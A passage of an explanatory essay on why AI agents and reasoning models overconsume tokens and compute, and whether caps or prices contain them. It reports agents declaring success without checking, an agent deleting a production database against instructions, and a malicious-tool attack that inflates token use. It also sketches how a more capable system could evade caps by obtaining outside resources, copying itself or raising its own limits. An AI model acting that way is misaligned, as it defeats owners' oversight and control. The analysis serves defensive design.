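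The paper presents selected failures without overall failure rates, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. Both models date from 2024, and the games might be trivial for much stronger models.

### When length costs nothing

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. When a program can check the answers, the simplest training reward is one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise, regardless of how long the reasoning is.

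Suppose a model solves 84 of 100 problems when it uses 2,000 tokens on each, and 85 when it uses 4,000. The extra correct answer takes 200,000 more tokens. Few customers would pay for that, but a grader that checks only answers gives the longer version a higher score, so training pushes the model to use more tokens unless developers penalize length.

This pressure lasts only while extra reasoning helps. Once accuracy levels off, the reward no longer affects the length of answers, so length can drift. *The Hot Mess of AI* reports similar accuracy for long and short attempts, as one would expect if models often reason past the useful point. But a model might also reason for longer on attempts where it has run into difficulty.

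A correctness reward discourages one kind of long response, because a model that reaches its token limit while still thinking scores zero. Yet at least one recent model often does this.

Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBank*, tried to improve agents by changing only the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools and decides what happens when something goes wrong. A second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the records of failed tasks, guessed at the causes and proposed repairs. The researchers tested whether each repair helped by more than chance would explain.

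One set of tests mainly used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. In four of six domains, the most common failure was "thinking-runaway", in which the model overran its reasoning budget and returned an empty reply. The successful repair turned reasoning off temporarily, and only after a runaway had occurred. On new programming problems, the improved harness raised the success rate from 58.1% to 71.8%.

Other repairs were less effective. Giving the model 16 times as many tokens did not produce the same gain, which suggests that a shortage of tokens was not the only problem. Turning reasoning off for every problem did not work as well either, so the reasoning must have been useful on many of them. A rival method that rewrites only the model's instructions found no improvement in 47 rounds on the programming problems.

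Luo and colleagues treat the AI's diagnoses as hypotheses, and at least one was wrong because it attributed a limit on what the model could do to missing knowledge. The fixes are better evidence than the diagnoses, because if a fix that triggers only after a runaway raises the success rate, then runaways were causing some of the failures.

Not every model overthinks. On competition mathematics, a larger Qwen model did, and the repair designed for the smaller one raised its success rate by 11 percentage points. But Gemini 3 Flash reasoned too little, so the repair never activated, and its success rate rose by about 15 points when the harness made it think more.

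Training on correct answers would not have rewarded the empty replies, but it may have rewarded long reasoning and left Qwen bad at detecting when to stop. This is speculation, because Luo and colleagues did not study how the model was trained.

### Why reasoning models repeat themselves

Some overlong reasoning is the same text repeated. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, using problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. They gave several open models 20 attempts at each problem and counted an attempt as looping if the same passage appeared at least 20 times.

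The results depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of attempts, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. Hard problems caused more loops than easy ones.

Pipis and colleagues compared OpenThinker3-1.5B with QwQ-32B, the larger model it had learned to imitate. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its attempts and QwQ-32B in 4%. A model that imitated QwQ-32B perfectly would loop no more often than QwQ-32B does, so they conclude that loops come largely from imperfect learning.

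One proposed explanation is that a student model repeats itself when it hasn't learned which step comes next. Suppose that at a difficult step in a proof, the teacher moves forward 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The student easily learns to restate the fact. But if it can't tell which of five possible ways forward is correct, it splits the 70% evenly and gives each 14%. Restating, at 30%, is now the most likely single choice, so at temperature zero the student restates the fact, arrives at the same step and restates it again.

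In general, if the easy move has probability p and the student can't distinguish n ways forward, it gets stuck when

p > (1 − p)/n

With p at 30%, three ways forward are enough.

Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on a maze in which a starting point leads to a junction with five paths, one of which ends at the goal. At temperature zero, the model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in about 5% of trials, while choosing a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the researchers shortened the paths, which made the right one easier to learn, the looping almost disappeared.

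On a contest problem about pairing up letters, the student similarly kept restating that each two-letter word was in alphabetical order. When the researchers gave the teacher the same unfinished reasoning, it moved on and made substantial progress.

Loops can also form when no step is hard. In a second version of the maze, the model should have tried all five paths equally often, but it had learned slight biases toward some paths that persisted from one visit to the next. At temperature zero, it revisited the path it was most biased toward about 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of trials. Adding a little randomness raised the success rate to about 99%. After training on walks that slightly favored untried paths, the model reached the goal every time, even at temperature zero.

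Once a model starts looping, each repetition tends to make the next more likely. In the maze, an endless loop in one of every thousand training examples was enough to cause this. The model behaved normally at first, but if it started looping, the probability that it would continue rose toward certainty. This resembles the self-imitation that may explain the models' behavior in the BioBlue games.

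Adding randomness breaks loops but does not correct what the model failed to learn. Even at a high temperature, the model in the harder maze averaged 67 moves, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Outright loops are probably rarer in everyday use than these figures suggest, since most providers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid them. Pipis and colleagues concede that the maze leaves out much of what happens in a real reasoning model.

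The same mechanism might apply to agents. The accounting agent's repair could have failed for many reasons, and trying again was the only option that was always available and easy. Nobody has published the evidence needed to check this, and the maze experiments involved text rather than tool calls.

### Agents that miss the end of a task

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied more than 1,600 records of agents at work and identified 14 ways that teams of agents fail, a list they call MAST. The most common is repeating steps, which accounts for 15.7% of failures. Failing to recognize when a task is finished accounts for another 12.4%.

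*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes the same percentages to its own agents. The figures match the originals so closely that they were probably copied, so they shouldn't count as a second measurement.

A newer study adds evidence, but it is not independent, because IBM carried it out with some of the researchers behind MAST. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied the list to 310 attempts by Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B to find the causes of faults in computer systems.

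Repetition was a poor sign of failure. It occurred in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports it in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Sebin and colleagues point out that an engineer also has to check the same measurement more than once to see whether a system is recovering.

That explanation may be too generous to the agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found that the vast majority of repeated tool calls were failed calls that the agent sent again without correcting them. It found no case in which fetching the same data twice helped. A few useless retries may do little harm for most agents, but the accounting agent's retries were harmful because there were 15,000 of them.

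Misjudging the end of a task is more serious. Sebin and colleagues reported that Kimi-K2's failed runs showed large increases in both stopping too early (46%) and missing the point at which to stop (43%). A maximizer would never stop too early, so a model that makes both mistakes probably has trouble judging whether it has finished. Kimi-K2 was also easily distracted. After a minor error, it often abandoned the fault it was supposed to investigate and began debugging its own scripts.

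These figures don't prove that missed stopping points cause failures. An agent that can't find the fault has more time to search aimlessly, so the long searches may be a result of failing.

Gemini 3 Flash's main weakness was declaring success without checking properly, the opposite of continuing to work because it is never certain the task is done. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found faulty checks in 66% of the model's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones.

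How much agents repeat themselves may also depend on how they share information. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), step repetition does not arise as a team failure when each agent keeps a separate record of events. This presumably refers to agents redoing one another's work, since an agent working alone can also repeat steps.

### A tool that runs up the bill

An outsider can make an agent consume far more than it needs. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions that each required one outside tool, first with a normal version, then with a malicious one designed to waste tokens.

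In the most extreme case, Mistral Large's average output rose from 87 tokens per question to 57,255, a 658-fold increase. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, that would raise the cost of an answer from less than half a cent to nearly $3. The smallest increase in any test was about 65-fold. The malicious tools also increased energy use 100- to 560-fold.

The agents still mostly gave the right answers. On one set of questions, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 98.1% with the honest tools and 96.2% with the malicious ones. It used 315 times as many tokens with the malicious tools. A company that checked only its agents' answers would therefore not notice the attack until it received the bill. The automatic defenses that Zhou and colleagues tried seldom caught the attack.

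The tests used open models in a simulator, so they do not show how well the attack would work on a company's own agents, which may have call limits. The models also had no budget and no instruction to save tokens. They usually carried on until they had the answer, whereas a person who had to fill in hundreds of pages of forms to look up one fact would probably complain or try another source.

### Was the cost missing or ignored?

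If extra consumption improves the score that a model is pursuing, the lack of a penalty for that consumption can explain it. This explanation fits long reasoning if the extra tokens yield even a few more correct answers. It also fits the malicious tool, because the agents finished their tasks by going along with it. In both cases, tokens are plausibly a variable that the score omits. The tool is the clearer example of indifference to token use, although an attacker, rather than the agent's own search for a better score, pushed consumption to an extreme. The case for long reasoning rests more on the logic of the reward than on any of these experiments.

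The repeated passages, empty replies and uncorrected tool calls did not bring the models closer to a correct answer, so they are better described as malfunctions. The same is probably true of most missed stopping points. Penalizing token use might end these failures sooner, but it wouldn't teach the model which choice to make.

BioBlue is the hardest of these experiments to classify. Its worst runs look the most like a paperclip maximizer, yet GPT-4o mini could read its penalty at every step. It kept consuming after the penalty had passed 100,000 points, so showing the penalty was not enough to make it stop, whether the cause was self-imitation or a habit of maximizing.

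## Do spending caps and prices on compute prevent runaway agents?

When an agent's goal leaves out resource use, its owner can add a cap or a price. A cap is a hard constraint that limits the agent to a set amount of the resource. A price changes the agent's objective by subtracting points for each unit it uses.

Suppose an agent has to analyze a large archive and can choose among four plans. Its objective counts only the quality of the result.

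| Plan | Quality | Server-hours | Score at a price of 1 point per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim | 60 | 1 | 59 |
| Standard | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Thorough | 95 | 100 | −5 |
| Exhaustive | 96 | 1,000 | −904 |

With no cap or price, the agent picks the exhaustive plan and spends 900 extra hours on the last point of quality. Either a cap of 20 hours or a price of one point per hour makes the standard plan its best option.

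Owners can set a cap or a price badly. A cap of 5 hours forces the agent to skim, which loses 30 points to save nine hours, and a cap of 1,000 hours changes nothing. At a price of 0.001 points per hour, the exhaustive plan still scores highest, by 95 points to 94.9. At 100 points per hour, every plan scores below zero, so the agent does best by doing nothing. The price doesn't have to be exact, though, because any price from about 0.06 to 3.3 points per hour leads the agent to choose the standard plan.

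A cap on compute can make a paperclip maximizer produce a moderate number of paperclips, but a price cannot. The maximizer uses all the compute it can get if the price is slightly below what the resulting paperclips are worth to it, and makes no paperclips if the price is slightly above.

A price works better than a cap when jobs differ in importance. If quality on another archive is worth 20 times as much, an agent that loses one point per hour switches to the thorough plan, while an agent with a 20-hour cap can't. But a price works only as well as the agent's estimates, whereas a cap also stops an agent that always expects its next attempt to succeed.

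In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared caps and prices as ways to control pollution when regulators don't know what it will cost companies to cut back. Roughly, a cap is safer if each extra unit of pollution does much more harm than the last, and a price is better if it does only slightly more. By that reasoning, a cap suits a shared server that crashes when its memory fills up, and a price suits an ordinary bill, where each extra dollar hurts about as much as the last.

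### Limits that halt and limits that report

Each kind of cap misses some runaway consumption. A spending limit covers whatever the account pays for, but it works only if charges appear quickly. A limit on steps catches loops of cheap calls, but an agent can rent 10,000 servers in one step. A time limit stops a conversation that would otherwise go on indefinitely, but an agent can still spend a lot of money in an hour. A limit on repeated failed calls would have stopped the accounting agent after five attempts, at a cost of about $17, but it doesn't stop an agent that fails in a new way each time. A limit on subtasks keeps an agent from creating too many helpers.

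Owners therefore combine them. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating teams of programming agents, recommends limiting a standard task to 50,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, and capping spending for each group of related tasks. The system warns at 80% of the limit, slows the agent down at 90% and halts it at 100%. In one of the project's case studies, a runaway agent used about $15 of tokens before anyone noticed. The paper estimates that ten or more such agents at once could cost over $100 an hour.

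A cap much tighter than ordinary use harms an agent's normal work. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested different limits on an agent that answers questions by searching a database. Under a generous limit, the agent needed about 13 rounds of tool calls on average for the larger set of 258 questions. A limit of 10 calls cut off 118 of them, and accuracy was only 63.6%. A limit of 30, a little over twice the average, cut off 11, and raising it further brought no measurable gain.

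A prepaid balance does not cap spending if it refills automatically. Branden Jenkins, the chief executive whose agent wasted $1,000 in a weekend, bought tokens from a prepaid wallet that he had set to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. He told Lichtenberg that many of his staff hit limits and have to ask for approval, while he has no such limit. The only remaining safeguard was that Jenkins might check a dashboard, which he happened to do.

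An owner may not know which kind of limit is in place. The Codex user whose July bill reached $812.47 had set a limit of $600. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports a similar problem in its own system, where everything an operator could inspect looked correct but nothing enforced the limit. The mistake cost nothing because the system was running a demonstration. The paper compares the mistake to a July 2025 case in which an agent deleted a production database after acknowledging an instruction not to touch it. It suggests asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the code that enforces the limit, because if none would, nobody has checked that the limit works.

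### OWASP's list

OWASP (2026), an open-source security community, publishes a list of the ten main risks of software built on large language models. "Unbounded consumption" rose from tenth place in 2025 to sixth in 2026, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Three quarters of the ranking is based on a vote among practitioners and the rest on a collection of 7,714 incidents, so the rise reflects practitioners' worries more than how often agents overspend.

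The 2026 entry recommends cost controls that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers that halt an agent when its consumption looks abnormal. Counting requests is no longer enough because, as Eilon Cohen told the security company ReversingLabs, a single request can set off hundreds of operations. The previous edition, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, also recommends timeouts, limits on queued and total actions, and software that keeps some functions running under heavy load.

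Both editions are mainly about attackers who run up a victim's bill, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet". Several of the 2025 recommendations, such as watermarking, deal with stolen models rather than spending. Still, a spending cap works the same way whether an attacker or a stuck agent is using the tokens.

### Prices in training

Developers mostly put a price on compute during training, when they reward reasoning models for keeping their answers short. The method in *ExpThink* (2026) gives a long correct answer only part of the usual reward. When that part was zero, the penalty for length was too high, and a small model learned to write very short and mostly wrong answers. It scored 7.92% on a hard mathematics contest, compared with 28.8% when long correct answers earned half the usual reward. Raising the share to 70% improved accuracy by another two to seven points on most tests, but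 made the answers more than 50% longer. That penalty may be too low, and the paper describes the result as impractical, although someone who badly needs correct answers might pay for the extra tokens.

Even a tiny price can have a large effect because of how training works. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and the algorithm reinforces an answer according to

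(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model gives four correct answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. With a penalty of 0.01 points per thousand tokens, the rewards are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. With a penalty of one point per thousand tokens, they are 0, −1, −2 and −3. The formula turns both sets into 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. As *LEAD* (2026) points out, the size of the penalty cancels out whenever all the answers are correct, so a small penalty then has the same effect as a large one.

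The same would happen when all the answers are wrong, which might explain a result in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026). Training with a bonus for short correct answers cut token use by 59% with no significant loss of accuracy. Adding a penalty for long wrong answers eventually ruined the model, even when the penalty was 30 times weaker than the bonus. On a problem the model can't solve, giving up quickly minimizes the penalty, and the model may then give up on problems it could have solved.

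Caps seem easier to get right than prices in training. *DLER* (2025) gave no reward to any answer over a fixed length and, with some other adjustments, shortened reasoning by up to 70% without losing accuracy. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) had a model solve several problems within a shared token limit. Training stayed stable, while accuracy fell to zero in two versions with explicit length penalties. The paper concludes that hard limits are fundamentally better than penalties. That goes too far, because the bonus for short correct answers is also a price, and it worked. But *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) supports some caution about prices, since it found that stronger length penalties reduced accuracy more for the same saving, apparently because models began to cut useful reasoning along with the waste.

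### Telling an agent its budget

An owner can also state the price in the agent's instructions. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) told models that they had an imaginary $10,000 for 500 questions and that each web search had a set price, such as $100, which would allow 100 searches. The models responded unevenly to the price and often exceeded the budget, even when told how many searches they had left. Wu and colleagues conclude that something outside the model has to enforce the limit.

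Some of the searches were not useful. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, could already describe 150 of the subjects accurately from memory, and searching made its answers worse for 32% of these. A model with better judgment would skip such searches even if they were free.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, combined information with a cap. Their software showed an agent how many tool calls it had left and stopped it when it ran out. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard research questions:

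| Calls allowed per tool | Agent sees its budget | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Liu and colleagues' reported saving of 31.3% comes from comparing the bottom two rows of the table. Agents that knew their budget spent it better, but under the same cap of 10 calls, showing the budget raised the cost by about 30%. The display included an instruction to make the best use of resources, and with larger budgets it led agents to keep searching when they would otherwise have stopped.

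An agent could save more by abandoning hopeless tasks. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded attempts to five models and asked them at each step to estimate how much more of the budget they would need or declare the task impossible. On attempts that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping the first time a model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

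Whether that is worthwhile depends on the job. Suppose an owner pays $10 for each of 100 attempts, and 40 of them fail. Halving the cost of the failures saves $200. If the rule also prevents three successes, it pays off only when each success is worth less than about $67.

### What caps leave out

Capping one resource gives an agent a reason to use others, as when the Codex session used up its subscription and switched to a pay-per-use account. Owners often forget to count people's time as a resource. A programming agent near its token limit might skip its own tests and send the code straight to a reviewer. If this saves $2 in tokens but takes 20 minutes from a reviewer who earns $90 an hour, the company loses $28. Cohen also warns that a looping agent can use up a company's quotas with other services and slow down shared systems.

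A limit on each task doesn't cap total spending if an agent can create its own tasks. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, the 10,000 output tokens that *SPOQ* recommends for a task would cost 50 cents. An agent might start 100,000 such tasks and spend $50,000 without exceeding the limit on any of them. According to Lichtenberg, Uber reportedly used up its 2026 AI coding budget in four months, and Amazon reportedly spent $500 million in one month after giving staff access without usage caps.

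A cap on the total solves this only if agents can't all spend the same balance at once. The software can prevent that by reserving each job's maximum cost before it starts. If $10 remains and each job could cost up to $8, the first subagent reserves $8 and the others wait because only $2 is left.

Stopping an agent suddenly can also cause damage. An agent moving customer records might reach its limit after deleting the old copies but before saving the new ones. A warning at 80% of the limit helps only if the remaining 20% is enough to finish or undo the work. The database-searching agent received such a warning, but with a limit of 10 calls it had only about two left. A safer design keeps the old records until the new ones are complete, so the owner can stop the agent at any point without losing records.

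When an agent reaches its cap, someone also has to judge whether it is stuck or the job is just hard, often with little evidence beyond the agent's own report. If that person approves every request to raise the cap, it alerts them and delays the spending but doesn't limit it. If the agent's credentials let it change the billing settings, it can raise the cap itself.

### Would they hold a far more capable system?

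Most of these measures assume that the agent can't get resources elsewhere. Limits on steps, time and retries apply to the software that runs the agent, so they don't cover a program that the agent starts on another machine. A spending cap covers only the accounts its owner knows about, so it wouldn't cover money that a system earned, borrowed or stole through other accounts. Alerts help only if people can react before the harm is done.

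A physical limit is harder to evade. A data center with a 10-megawatt power line can't use 11 megawatts, whatever software it runs. But this limit applies only to that building, so a system that could copy itself to other data centers would escape it.

A cap also leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. The agent with 20 server-hours would still gain five points by finding another 80 elsewhere, so a more capable version has a reason to look for them. If its objective subtracted one point for every hour used on any server, it would turn down the extra hours even if they were free and nobody was watching. A price in the objective is the only one of these measures that wouldn't weaken as the system got better at finding resources.

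To rely on a price, developers would have to give the system an objective that really included it, and the price would have to cover land, electricity and other people's computers as well as tokens. Impact penalties are meant to cover such resources without listing each one, but they have worked mainly in small test environments. The system would also need an accurate measure of its own consumption that it could not falsify. The training experiments penalized only the length of answers, and the models that Wu and colleagues tested often overspent even when they could read the price.
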